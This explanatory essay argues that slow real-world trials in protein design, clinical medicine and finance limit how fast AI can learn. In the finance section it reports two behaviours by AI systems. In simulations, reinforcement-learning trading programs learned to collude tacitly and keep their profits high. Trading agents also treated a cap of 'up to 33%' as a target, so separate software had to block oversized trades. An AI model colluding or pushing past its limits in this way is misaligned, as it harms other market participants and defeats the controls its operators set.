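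OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published in November 2026, reports that general-purpose models can do much of this design by reasoning and writing code. In the first experiment, GPT-6.2 designed the three-dimensional shapes of small binders for five targets. Specialised biology models then worked out the chain of amino acids that should fold into each shape and chose which designs to test. The company Onava made 322 of these designs, and 35 bound their targets.

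That is a success rate of 10.9%, which 凤凰网's *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026) compares with the 19% in the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design program. Success varied widely between targets. According to oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026), 18 of the 35 hits were against IL-17A, a protein involved in inflammation, and only one was against TrkA. Changing an existing antibody is much easier than starting from nothing, and when the models redesigned the loops with which small antibodies grip their target, 128 of 182 new versions bound.

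*Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026) describes a larger experiment at Anthropic. Two Claude models each received a list of targets, a computing budget and a long guide to binder design. They chose where on each target the binders should attach, installed the specialised design programs and delivered 30 ranked designs per target after 24 to 48 hours. No person took part in any design decision. Two outside laboratories tested 1,320 designs, of which 354 (27%) bound to their targets. Of the designs that Claude ranked first, 49% bound. We can't conclude from this that Claude is better at the task than GPT-6.2, because Claude relied on specialised programs to generate the shapes and the targets were mostly different.

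Early projects tested between 10,000 and 100,000 designs to find binders, while Claude delivered 30 designs per target. This may be the best example in medicine of computation replacing trials. However, one of the 15 targets yielded no binder. If every design had an independent 27% chance of binding, all 30 would fail only about once in 13,000 batches, so the difficulty lies partly in the target, and a hard target may still need many rounds.

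In an essay on what AI would need to make medical discoveries, Jorge Reis-Filho and Liang Chang explain that protein design advanced first because it has quick tests and the store of measured protein structures that AlphaFold learned from. They place it close to software in how easily a learner can check its answers. They put the biology of whole organisms and patients at the other end, where the answer may take years.

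### What sets the pace in a laboratory

Once the design takes only a day or two, laboratory work is the slow part. McCarty lists some of the delays in *Levers for Biological Progress*, a response to Amodei's 2024 essay. Copying a piece of DNA and putting it into living cells, a step in almost every molecular biology experiment, takes up to a week. Human cells divide about once a day. The gut bacterium *E. coli* divides every 20 minutes, and a bacterium from a salt marsh in Georgia every 9.4 minutes, so biologists could save a day or two per experiment by switching species.

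Some experiments don't need living cells. SAMPLE, a robotic laboratory at the University of Wisconsin, makes proteins in a mixture of cell parts and takes about nine hours to make and test a requested design. Four copies of its control program each ran 20 rounds of experiments on an enzyme, choosing new versions based on earlier results, and all four found versions that withstand heat much better. At nine hours a round, 20 rounds take about a week of continuous running. A graduate student who needed a week for each round would take about five months.

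Fast automated experiments help little if the software misinterprets their results. In 2023 Szymanski and colleagues reported that the A-Lab, an automated laboratory in Berkeley that makes solid materials, had produced 41 new compounds in 17 days, out of 58 it attempted. Outside chemists re-examined the data and concluded that none of the compounds was new. The laboratory's software had misread some of the X-ray patterns that identify a material. Reed warns about this situation, in which a system learns quickly from a faulty score.

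Other failures have causes that no program was checking for. McCarty quotes Sam Rodriques, who ran a biology laboratory in London, describing a project that kept failing for no visible reason. After six months, his group found that a chemical was leaking out of a rubber gasket and interfering with the reaction. Rodriques expects people to stay involved until a robot can pick up the dish and notice an oily film that should not be there.

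Automation shortens each round of experiments and lets many run side by side. It probably helps less with diseases that develop slowly. Alzheimer's disease takes decades to appear, so researchers who want quick answers have to study something that resembles it.

### Why a good laboratory result may mean little

To become a medicine, a protein that binds its target must also avoid affecting other proteins, stay intact in the body, have the intended effect on the disease and do no serious harm. Researchers first test for these properties in cell cultures and animals. The "predictive validity" of such a model is how well success in it predicts success in patients.

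Jack Scannell, an analyst of the drug industry, thinks that predictive validity matters more than the number of candidates a company can test. Laboratories have become much faster at making and testing molecules since 1950, yet the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, halved about every nine years until at least 2010. Scannell and his colleagues named this decline Eroom's law, which is Moore's law with "Moore" spelled backwards. To explain it, Scannell and Jim Bosley suggested in a 2016 paper that companies may have lost predictive validity as they gained speed, for instance by replacing sick animals with isolated proteins.

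A simplified version of their mathematics shows how much this could cost. Suppose the true benefit of a company's candidate drugs follows a bell curve, and a laboratory score has a correlation of ρ with that benefit. A useless score has ρ = 0 and a perfect one has ρ = 1. If the company tests *N* candidates and takes the highest scorer forward, the expected benefit of that drug, in standard deviations above the average candidate, is

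expected benefit = ρ × *m*(*N*)

where *m*(*N*) is the expected highest value among *N* draws from a standard bell curve. It is 3.24 for a thousand draws and 4.86 for a million.

| Correlation between score and benefit | Best of 1,000 candidates | Best of 1 million candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| 0.6 | 1.9 | 2.9 |

Raising the correlation from 0.4 to 0.6 helps as much as testing a thousand times as many candidates. In Scannell and Bosley's more detailed model, a gain of 0.1 can outweigh a tenfold or even hundredfold increase in testing.

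This gives reason to doubt that faster laboratories alone will produce more cures. AI could still help, because a system that reasons well might build better models of disease or notice which existing ones mislead. But nobody can measure ρ in the laboratory. Researchers learn whether rats predict human results only after drugs have been tested in both rats and people, so building better models requires results from patients.

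### What AI-designed drugs have done in patients

A drug that passes its laboratory and animal tests goes through three phases of clinical trials. Each clinical trial involves many people, so it can contain thousands of trials in the sense of single attempts. Phase I usually gives the drug to a few dozen healthy volunteers to find a safe dose. Phase II gives it to perhaps a hundred or several hundred patients to see whether it seems to work. Phase III compares it with a dummy pill or the usual treatment in hundreds or thousands of patients. A computer randomly assigns these patients to the two groups, called arms. Regulators rely mainly on phase III.

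Insilico Medicine used AI to pick a target for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a lung-scarring disease, and to design a molecule against it, rentosertib. In *Nature Medicine* in 2025, Xu and colleagues reported a phase II trial with 71 patients in China. After 12 weeks, the 18 patients on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more than at the start, while the 17 on placebo had lost 20 millilitres. The result is encouraging but imprecise, because the plausible range for the drug (11 to 186 millilitres) overlaps with the range for the placebo (−116 to 76).

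Jayatunga and colleagues counted trial results across the industry in 2024. Of the AI-discovered molecules that had finished phase I, 80–90% had succeeded, well above the usual rate. Of those that had finished phase II, about 40% had succeeded, which is roughly normal. AI seems to have learned to design molecules that people tolerate, but there was no sign yet that it chose better diseases or targets. The phase II figure came from only about ten drugs, though, and four successes in ten are consistent with a true rate anywhere from 12% to 74%.

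Zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill developed using physics simulation and machine learning, is one of the drugs from computer-aided design that are furthest along in development. Its owner, Takeda, announced in December 2025 that the pill had succeeded in phase III trials. Psoriasis treatments can be tested quickly because doctors can see within 16 weeks whether a patient's skin has cleared.

Reis-Filho and Chang had two teams of AI agents revisit 20 major decisions by drug companies to see what AI could have done about past failures. The agents used only the evidence available at the time of each decision. Sometimes they decided better than the companies had. In other cases they made the same mistake, because the evidence that would have prevented it did not yet exist. The same agents reached different conclusions when they received later evidence. The experiment was small and informal, but it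 found both cases where the answer was already in the data and cases where it was not, and Yudkowsky and Soares's argument has to account for both.

### Could a clinical trial take one year?

In a 2026 interview, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel told Amodei that most clinical trials fail because the drug does not work. Amodei guessed that trials would become much faster as AI designed better drugs, and might take one year. This goes further than the 2024 essay, which counted clinical trials among the limits on what intelligence can do.

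Ruxandra Teslo (2026), in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, replies that Amodei conflates a drug's chance of success, now about 10% for drugs entering clinical trials, with the length of the trial. A better drug is more likely to succeed, but researchers still have to recruit patients at many hospitals, satisfy regulators and wait for the drug to act.

Suppose a company starts ten drugs a year and each needs seven years of trials. At today's success rate of about 10%, it gets one approved drug a year. If AI raised the rate to 50%, the company would get five, a large gain for patients. But the first of the better drugs would still take seven years to arrive, and AI would have to wait as long as before to learn from each result.

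Clinical trials have sometimes been very fast, which gives Amodei's guess some support. In 2020 Pfizer and BioNTech tested their Covid-19 vaccine in a trial of more than 43,000 people. The trial began in late July, and by November the final count was 162 cases among people who received a placebo and 8 among those who received the vaccine. Besides money, this was possible because the disease was common, the vaccine prevented 95% of cases, and people fell ill within weeks. Of these three conditions, a drug designer can influence only how well the drug works.

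Teslo's example at the other extreme is osteoporosis, which weakens bones, mostly in women after menopause. Removing a rat's ovaries causes bone loss much like that in women, and the rat's response to a drug predicts a patient's well. Partly for this reason, 83.7% of phase III trials for osteoporosis succeed, compared with about 57.8% across all diseases. The designer's problem is largely solved in this field. Yet by Teslo's count only two drugs are in late-stage development, because a phase III trial needs 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years and costs $500 million to $1 billion.

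### How many fractures a trial has to wait for

These trials are large because fractures are rare. Suppose 2% of untreated people have a fracture within three years, and a new drug reduces this to 1.4%. In a trial with 1,000 people in each arm, the expected counts would be 20 fractures without the drug and 14 with it. Chance alone typically changes the difference between the two counts by about 6, so researchers could not tell whether the drug worked.

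The number of people needed in each arm is approximately

*n* = (1.96 + 1.28)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the fracture rates without and with the drug. The 1.96 limits the chance of seeing a difference where there is none to 5%. The 1.28 gives the trial a 90% chance of detecting a drug that works, which statisticians call its power. With *p*₁ = 0.02 and *p*₂ = 0.014, the bracket is 0.0334 and the squared difference is 0.000036, so *n* is about 9,750.

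In a trial of that size, researchers expect 195 fractures in one arm and about 137 in the other. The gap is now 58, and luck typically changes it by about 18, so luck alone is unlikely to explain it. The two arms total 19,500 people, somewhat more than Teslo's range. A sponsor that accepted 80% power would need about 14,600, which is within that range.

If fractures occur at a steady rate, a trial lasting Amodei's one year would produce a third as many, and by the same formula it would need about 29,600 people in each arm to be equally convincing. A government could pay for a trial with 59,000 people, as some did for vaccines. But three times as many people would have to take an unproven drug, and the trial would provide no evidence about the second year of treatment.

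### What better reasoning can change

A learner that reasons better can reduce *n* in several ways, and the effect is often large.

| Trial | Rate without the drug | Rate with the drug | People per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 2% | 1.4% | 9,750 |
| Drug that works better | 2% | 1% | 3,100 |
| Patients at higher risk | 6% | 4.2% | 3,130 |
| Better drug and higher-risk patients | 6% | 3% | 1,000 |

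A drug that prevents half of fractures needs a trial a third the size of one for a drug that prevents 30%. So Teslo's two variables are not fully independent. Using a program to predict from scans and records who is likely to break a bone, and enrolling those patients, has about the same effect. But high-risk patients are scarcer and take longer to find, and the result may not apply to everyone else. Smaller trials are cheaper and easier to recruit for, but each patient still needs to be followed for three years.

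Trials can shorten follow-up by using a surrogate endpoint, an early measurement that regulators accept in place of the outcome that matters to the patient, such as bone density in place of fractures. Bone density can be measured in every participant, so researchers don't have to wait for rare events. If a drug raises density by half the typical difference between people, 85 participants per arm are enough to detect the effect.

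The risk is that a treatment improves the measurement without helping the patient. In 1990 Riggs and colleagues published a four-year trial of fluoride in 202 women with osteoporosis. Fluoride raised the density of the spine by 35% but did not significantly reduce spinal fractures, and the women who took it had three times as many fractures elsewhere. The new bone was denser but weaker. A search-based learner that used bone density as its reward would have rated fluoride highly.

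Researchers test whether a surrogate is reliable by comparing it with the real outcome in many finished trials. AI can help by finding candidate surrogates and analysing the combined results. Teslo describes a 12-year effort to have regulators accept bone density as a surrogate for osteoporosis drugs. Teslo says the effort was held up because the data were scattered among companies, no company had much reason to pay for a tool that all its competitors could use, and the approval process was long and opaque, rather than because of the science.

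Greater confidence in a drug before a trial could also reduce the evidence that the trial has to supply. In a trial with 90% power and a 5% chance of a false alarm, a positive result would raise the drug's chance of working from 10% to 67%, or from 90% to over 99%. A regulator who trusted an AI's prediction that a drug would probably work could therefore accept a smaller trial. This is the strongest reply to Teslo, who rejects the idea that trials might become a formality. She points out that most AI systems in drug development learn mainly from cell cultures and animals, and that such systems will not make predictions close to certainty. A regulator could trust a prediction of 90% only if about nine in ten past predictions of 90% had come true in patients.

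For this reason Teslo separates learning from validation. Phase III trials mostly validate a drug by testing whether it works under set conditions. Researchers use early trials, which are small and quick, to learn how a drug behaves in the body and how the disease responds. These are the results an AI most needs in order to improve, and laboratory work cannot replace them. Teslo wants regulators to make early trials easier to start. In Australia an ethics committee reviews most of them and companies only notify the regulator, while companies running them in the United States must also file with the Food and Drug Administration. Industry leaders told her that Australian sites start giving drugs to patients about twice as fast.

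### What it cannot change

Some harms appear late, however well a drug is designed. Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx in 2004, after a trial planned to last three years found extra heart attacks and strokes. In the original analysis, the difference appeared only after 18 months, so a one-year trial would probably have missed it. Detecting rare harms also takes many patients. To be 95% sure that a side effect affects fewer than one person in 1,000, researchers have to treat about 3,000 people without seeing a case. The same arithmetic requires a self-driving car to cover 240 million miles.

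AI software that never touches a patient can face the same wait. Swedish researchers tested whether radiologists who use AI to read mammograms, the X-rays that screen for breast cancer, do as well as two radiologists without it. They enrolled about 106,000 women between April 2021 and December 2022, then waited up to two years to count the cancers that appeared between screenings, which are often ones the first screening missed. Gommers and colleagues published the final results in *The Lancet* in January 2026, nearly five years after the first woman joined. The radiologists with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it.

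Cancers between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, at 1.55 per 1,000 women compared with 1.76, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers designed the trial to test whether AI was much worse, and it ruled that out. By the sample-size formula, a trial would need nearly 790,000 women in each arm to have 90% power to detect a 12% reduction. Showing that AI prevents deaths from breast cancer would take even longer. Newer versions of the software came out in the meantime, so the trial's results were for a program that was by then five years old.

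The length of trials also affects which diseases AI will help first. Teslo cites a 2015 study in which Eric Budish and colleagues examined private spending on cancer research. Regulators accepted surrogate endpoints in about 92% of approvals for blood cancers and about half of those for solid tumours, and blood cancers received 112% more private investment. Budish and colleagues estimated that cutting a year from the time a drug takes to reach the market would raise research spending on it by 7–23%. Even if an AI could design good drugs for every disease, companies would probably still start with those that could be tested quickly. Drugs for ageing would be among the last, because a trial of whether a drug makes people live longer would have to follow large numbers of people for decades.

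## Finance: learning in a market that reacts to the learner

Finance looks like one of the best places outside games for a program to learn by trial and error. Results are measured in money, so nobody has to judge who won. A program acts by sending an electronic order and can see the result within seconds, while a drug company waits years. According to Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026), the start-up Nof1 follows DeepMind's game-playing research and hopes to use live markets to train AI.

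A trader can make money by luck, nobody can replay a trading day, and prices and rivals respond to what the trader does.

### How long it takes to tell skill from luck

Investors often judge a strategy by its Sharpe ratio, which is its average yearly return above that of cash, divided by the typical size of the swings in that return. A strategy that beats cash by 8% a year on average, with typical swings of 16%, has a Sharpe ratio of 0.5. Averaging over more years reduces the effect of luck, but only by the square root of their number. The usual test statistic is therefore

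*t* ≈ Sharpe ratio × √(years)

Researchers usually want a *t*-statistic of at least 2. A worthless strategy lands at least that far from zero, in either direction, about 5% of the time. A strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 0.5 takes 16 years to reach a *t* of 2 on average, so it passes only about half the time after 16 years. It needs about 31 years to have an 80% chance of passing. Checking returns daily instead of yearly doesn't help, because the average daily gain is so small compared with the daily swings.

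Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, ran into this problem when testing trading programs built on language models. With about a year of returns, the 95% range for a program's Sharpe ratio was typically 3.9 wide, close to the 3.92 the formula predicts. A program with a measured ratio of 1 could therefore have a true ratio anywhere from about −1 to 3. Runs of the same model that differed only in random seed ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average.

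Testing many strategies on the same prices makes it more likely that a worthless one will look good. If a learner tries 1,000 unrelated, worthless strategies on one year of prices, the best of them will have a measured Sharpe ratio of about 3.2 by luck.

### One history

AlphaZero can test a strategy by playing more games. A trader can instead run a backtest, which applies a strategy to recorded prices. The trader can replay the records repeatedly, but they always contain the same crashes in the same order.

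A backtest can also easily include information from the future. Wang tested a simple rule that buys a share after good company news and bets against it after bad news. The rule appeared to earn 0.32% per trade when the backtest matched headlines to prices by date, because many of the headlines it traded on came out after the market had closed. It lost 0.07% per trade when it could use headlines only after publication. EconoTimes' *Random Validation Days Inflated AI Trading Scores, Everesteer Tests Show* describes a similar fault in tests of futures-trading agents. Scores on randomly chosen days were well above scores on private test data in 26 of 28 runs, and the gaps were smaller when testing followed date order.

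Language models may also remember the period they are tested on. Wang asked one model how individual shares had moved during 2022, without giving it any data. Its guesses had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the actual moves, where 1 is a perfect ranking. For dates after its training ended, the correlation fell to 0.25, which could be due to chance.

A live test avoids this problem, but nobody can repeat it. *LiveTradeBench* (Yu, Li and You, 2025) tested language models in live markets for 50 days, and a model released later cannot trade live on those same days.

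### When trades change prices

Buying a large number of shares pushes up the price the buyer pays, whereas a chess position stays the same however many people study it. Wang's backtest estimates this cost as the share's typical daily price movement times the square root of the order's fraction of the day's trading. Suppose $1 billion of a share changes hands each day, its price typically moves 2% a day, and a trader correctly expects it to rise 0.3%. By this estimate, a $22.5 million order would cost 0.3%, cancelling the expected gain.

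| Order | Cost of moving the price | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 0.02% | $280 |
| $10 million | 0.2% | $10,000 |
| $100 million | 0.63% | −$332,000 |

By this formula, no order size would earn more than $10,000, so even a perfect forecast is worth a limited amount.

Rival investors also learn. McLean and Pontiff (2016) studied 97 patterns that academics had reported as predicting share returns. Returns from trading on these patterns were 58% lower after publication. They attribute up to 26 percentage points of the fall to luck in the original findings, and the rest to investors trading on the published research.

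Competition can make a trading strategy's success impossible to confirm from its returns, rather than just slow to confirm. Suppose a strategy starts with a Sharpe ratio of 0.5, and competition halves the ratio every five years. Its *t* rises to about 0.9 after nine years and then falls, because the accumulated noise grows proportionally faster than the accumulated profit. Waiting longer would therefore never confirm from the returns that the strategy had worked. For *t* to reach 2, the ratio would have to take about 27 years to halve. A learner could still do better with other evidence, such as a good reason to expect the pattern.

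### Information that does not exist yet

Reed, who argues that AI needs practice on real problems, claims more generally that some of the data it would need from markets is impossible to simulate because it does not exist until people act. For example, nobody can look up how many people will buy a new product at $12, because most of them have never considered it. Reed traces the idea to the economist Friedrich Hayek and notes that Ludwig von Mises made the point first.

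Reed compares the problem to a board game, Twilight Imperium, that takes about 12 hours to play. He spends weeks planning before each game, and within minutes the other players have made his plans useless.

In an experiment described in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026), the AI models Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece and no human help. All 15 lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra lost the least, an average of $89 per business, but sold nothing. The public results page, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, shows four sales and a $177 loss for a business called Santa Picked Up. Few human founders make a profit in their first three days either, so these results are weak evidence of what the models could do in a year.

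Reed's claim is strongest for actions unlike anything people have tried. By contrast, a supermarket that raises the price of milk by two pence can predict the result quite well from earlier price changes. Where the claim holds, it implies a limit only on the speed of learning, since a company can still get the missing information by putting the product on sale.

### Self-play among simulated traders

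AI might also practice in a simulated market filled with programs that learn from each other, as AlphaZero learned from its copies. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, self-play ideally produces a strategy that no opponent can beat on average. That guarantee doesn't extend to markets, which have many players, but self-play can still work without it. In 2019 the poker program Pluribus, which trained against copies of itself, beat professionals at six-player tables, though poker has fixed rules and every player wants to win chips.

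If every trader in a simulated market is a copy with the same information, none has a lasting advantage, and after fees they lose money as a group. Real trading profits often come from traders with other aims, such as an airline that buys fuel contracts to protect itself against rising prices, or a pension fund that has to sell shares to pay pensions. The designer has to add such traders to the simulator, using records of their past behavior.

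Trading programs can also learn strategies that work only with each other. In simulations by Dou, Goldstein and Ji, programs trained by reinforcement learning learned, without communicating, to hold back from competing, which kept their profits high. A human rival who traded normally could disrupt this cooperation.

Simulated opponents are more useful for finding weaknesses. Spooner and Savani (2020) trained a market maker, a program that continually offers both to buy and to sell, against an opponent that chose the market conditions. The market maker performed better in adverse markets than programs trained without the opponent. Trading firms could use such training to prepare for bad conditions, but not to predict which conditions will occur.

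The closest comparison between simulated and real markets is *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital*, by Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026). Their company ran a play-money market with 36,651 AI agents, then let 3,505 agents trade real cryptocurrency for 21 days. In both markets, crowds of agents rushed into the same tokens. On the third day of the real market, 1,544 of 3,454 active accounts bought one token within an hour, although the agents could not talk to each other. Each purchase made the token look more popular to the next agent. The simulation predicted this herding, but Barton and colleagues do not treat that as evidence that the agents could trade reliably with real money.

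### Where trial and error has worked

Programs have learned well in parts of finance that involve many small, similar decisions, such as how to split up a large order. A fund that wants to buy a million shares can buy them all at once and push the price up, or spread the purchase over the day and risk the price rising in the meantime. Nevmyvaka, Feng and Kearns (2006) trained a program on a year and a half of detailed records from the Nasdaq exchange, and it cut trading costs substantially compared with simpler methods. In 2017 the *Financial Times* reported that JPMorgan was splitting orders with a program that had learned from billions of real and simulated trades.

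A bank that has sold an option, a contract that lets the buyer purchase a share at a fixed price, can hedge its risk by continually adjusting how many of the shares it holds. Buehler and colleagues showed in *Deep Hedging* (2019) that a neural network can learn to do this in a simulated market, including when each adjustment costs money.

Both jobs produce evidence quickly. If the average gain from a better decision is one hundredth of the typical random variation in a single trade's result, reaching a *t*-statistic of 2 takes 40,000 independent trades. A bank that makes 1,000 such trades a day has enough after 40 days, while an investor who makes one a month would need more than 3,000 years. The bank can also score each trade against the market price when the order arrived, which removes much of the random variation. Past records make a good simulator because a small order barely changes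 what other traders do. A bad decision also costs little.

### Language models in live markets

The broader job of deciding what to buy offers far fewer independent trials. Since 2025, several groups have given this job to language models. The best-known contest is Nof1's Alpha Arena, and ThinkAdvisor (2026) describes a later round of it. In another, HKU Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World*, ten models traded on live currency prices.

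| Test | Length | Size | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha Arena, cryptocurrency (Sina) | 17 days, October–November 2025 | 6 models, $10,000 each | From +22% to −63%; four of six lost money |
| Alpha Arena, US technology shares (ThinkAdvisor) | 2 weeks, late 2025 | 8 models in 4 contests, $10,000 per entry | About a third of all the money lost; 6 of 32 entries made a profit |
| Crypto tokens (Barton and colleagues) | 21 days, early 2026 | 3,505 agents, over 5,000 ether | 41% of accounts made a profit in the best group of active users |
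| Currencies (HKU Business School) | 6 weeks from April 2026 | 10 models, $100,000 each | From +9.9% to −15.1% |

None of these results is compared with holding the market. The contests were also too short to identify a good trader. By the formula above, a strategy would need a Sharpe ratio above 9 to reach a *t* of 2 in a 17-day contest, and hardly any investor sustains a ratio that high. The pattern of losses across contests is more informative. ThinkAdvisor cites a blogger who followed 11 such contests and found that the median model made money in only two.

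Trading costs are one likely cause. In the second Alpha Arena round, Alibaba's Qwen made 1,418 trades, while Grok 4.20, the best performer, made 158 under the same instructions. In Barton and colleagues' market each trade cost 2.3%, so a token had to rise almost 5% before an agent could buy and sell it without a loss. How a trading program uses its model also matters. Qian, Peng and colleagues (2025) found in *When Agents Trade* that the agent's design affected live results more than the choice of language model.

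Wang's backtest is longer than the live contests and includes comparisons they lack. Wang ran six small and mid-sized models 91 times over a rising market, a falling one and a crash. No run had a statistically significant alpha, the return left after subtracting what the market and common investing styles would have earned. In 2026 the best model averaged 8.1%, while a fund tracking the S&P 500 made 12.1% and a simple rule that follows price trends made 19.0%. The models' trades were about as good as buying or selling a random company in the same industry.

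Klement (2026), in *AI cannot pick stocks*, describes a backtest on Chinese shares in which Qwen 3.6 Plus returned 85.3% from the start of 2024 to April 2026, compared with 36.9% for the index. But Wang reports that most of the models' returns on a benchmark of Chinese shares, apparently the same test, came from the market and from investing styles.

This record may understate what AI can do. The contests used models since replaced by stronger ones and gave them little of the research that professional funds pay for. Alexander Izydorczyk, a former head of data science at the hedge fund Coatue, wrote on his blog that people with a working AI strategy would keep quiet about it. Founders with lucky results, as with prediction markets, have an incentive to publicize them.

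Training a model this way would also be expensive. Entries in the second round of Alpha Arena lost an average of about $3,300. At that rate, 44 million trials, the number of chess games AlphaZero played, would cost almost $150 billion.

### How to survive being wrong

A trader who loses everything can't place another trade, so a ruinous loss is a trap in the learning theorists' sense. It can happen even to a trader with a real advantage. The Kelly criterion, a formula for the stake that makes money grow fastest in the long run, is

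*f* = (*rp* − (1 − *p*)) / *r*

where *f* is the fraction of the trader's money to stake, *p* is the chance of winning and *r* is the profit per dollar staked. For a bet that doubles the stake 55% of the time and loses it otherwise, *f* is 10%. A trader who thinks the chance is 65% will stake 30%. The table shows what $100 becomes after 100 such bets if the trader wins 55 of them.

| Share staked each time | Money after 100 bets |
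|---|---|
| 5% | $146 |
| 10% | $165 |
| 20% | $99 |
| 30% | $20 |

Staking half the ideal amount gives up some growth, but staking three times the ideal amount loses most of the money. For this reason Bill Benter, who made a fortune betting on Hong Kong horse races with a statistical model, staked less than the formula recommended.

Language models have handled this badly. *KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026) had models bet on a replay of the 2023–24 English Premier League football season. Every model lost money on average over five attempts. The best lost 8%, and several went broke at least once. The bookmakers' margin of about 5% made winning hard, but a model that found no advantage could have kept nearly all its money by betting a penny at a time, which the rules allowed.

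A position limit caps how much a trader can hold in any one investment. If a fund doesn't borrow and never puts more than 1% of its money into one company's shares, it loses at most 1% when that company collapses, and it can learn from the mistake. Borrowing undoes this protection. In its first season, Alpha Arena let models hold positions 20 times as large as their own money, and at that size a 5% price move against the position wipes out the account.

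Something other than the trader has to enforce the limit. Barton and colleagues found that agents treated an instruction to put "up to 33%" into a token as a target, so the company's software separately blocked any trade above a fixed size. In 2012, a faulty software update at the trading firm Knight Capital sent many unintended orders and cost the firm more than $400 million in 45 minutes. One of its accounts had a $2 million limit, but no automatic control enforced it.

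Limits on how much a program can invest reduce its profits, because money held in cash misses any rise, but they can also reduce its losses. When Wang told one model to keep 30% of its money in cash in uncertain markets, its largest fall from a peak shrank by 9.4 percentage points. Smaller positions don't slow down learning whether a strategy works, because halving every stake halves both the average profit and the swings, which leaves the Sharpe ratio unchanged. But small orders don't show how a large order would move the price, so a program that has only placed $100,000 orders has to raise its limit in steps before placing a $10 million order, as self-driving car companies did with their mileage.

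## What slow trials imply for forecasts of AI capability

Forecasters disagree about whether AI will transform the world within a few years or over several decades. Much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about how many real trials AI will need and how long those trials will take.

### Three forecasts

Narayanan and Kapoor give the slowest forecast. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they predict that AI's large effects on the economy and society will take decades, because they expect AI to learn most jobs by doing them, separately in each sector. They say this would hold however fast AI companies improved their methods, since they think both the benefits and the dangers come mainly from putting AI to use. An extremely capable model that had not been put to use would therefore not disprove their forecast. As evidence that use lags behind availability, they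 cite a study of American adults in August 2024, which found that 40% used generative AI, but that this use amounted to only 0.5–3.5% of working hours.

The forecast gives no dates, which makes it hard to check. The AI Futures Project guesses that the forecasters have 50 to 100 years in mind, because they draw a comparison with the gap between the Industrial Revolution and electricity.

Amodei predicts that AI will fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten years, starting when AI reaches the level of his "country of geniuses". In 2024 he thought that could happen as early as 2026. He is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in five to ten years, but very sceptical of 100 years in a single year. This looks odd, because the average rate of progress in the first case would be at least as high as in the second.

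If trials set a minimum wait, adding AI scientists can produce more cures but can't produce the first one sooner. Suppose a cure takes four rounds of experiments, each lasting a year and building on the one before. After one year nobody has a cure, however many AI scientists are at work. After four years, a thousand teams working in parallel could have a thousand cures. Amodei's later essay *The Adolescence of Technology* still allows that the response time of the physical world may limit AI.

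The AI Futures Project expects the fastest change. *AI 2027*, its scenario from April 2025, placed superhuman programming and superintelligence within months of each other in 2027. The group now focuses on a milestone it calls the Automated Coder, an AI good enough that a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write code. When the group published its *AI Futures Model* (2025), one of its forecasters, Eli Lifland, gave a 30% chance that superintelligence would follow the Automated Coder within a year and a 60% chance within three years. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028.

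The group's model leaves out the kind of trial that Narayanan and Kapoor care about most. It assumes data improves in proportion to algorithms, so a lab that invents better training methods also gets whatever data it needs. Lifland thinks dropping this assumption would make the forecast timeline a bit longer. The group also says its conversion from skill at AI research to skill at everything else is very rough.

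| Forecaster | Forecast | Assumption about trials |
|---|---|---|
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Large effects over decades | AI has to learn by use in each sector, and safety limits how fast use can grow |
| Amodei | 50–100 years of biology in 5–10 | Each discovery needs a few unavoidable rounds, but many can run at once |
| AI Futures Project | Superintelligence probably within three years of the Automated Coder | The trials that matter most run on computers, and data keeps pace with algorithms |

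The forecasts also assume different conditions. In its mid-2026 update, the AI Futures Project said its dates apply if development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast takes into account regulation and public caution, which they think will and should slow AI in dangerous fields.

### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up one part of a job helps only as much as that part matters. If AI speeds up a share *f* of a project by a factor *S* and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole project goes faster by

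speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*S*)

Suppose a project takes 100 days, with 90 spent thinking and 10 spent waiting for experiments. An AI that thinks 1,000 times faster cuts the 90 days to about two hours, so the project takes 10.09 days and is 9.9 times faster. If only 30 of the 100 days were spent thinking, the project would take 70.03 days and be 1.4 times faster.

| Share of the work that is thinking | Thinking 10 times faster | 100 times faster | 1,000 times faster | Infinitely fast |
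|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 91 | 100 |

For most projects, the share of the work that AI can speed up matters much more than how much faster AI makes it. In *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, Duraisamy puts that share at perhaps 90% for pure mathematics, where a researcher needs little more than a whiteboard and a laptop. He suggests 30% for commercial aviation, because a manufacturer must also build prototypes, run thousands of hours of physical tests, convince regulators, set up factories and retrain pilots. These are illustrative guesses, but the difference between them is probably about right.

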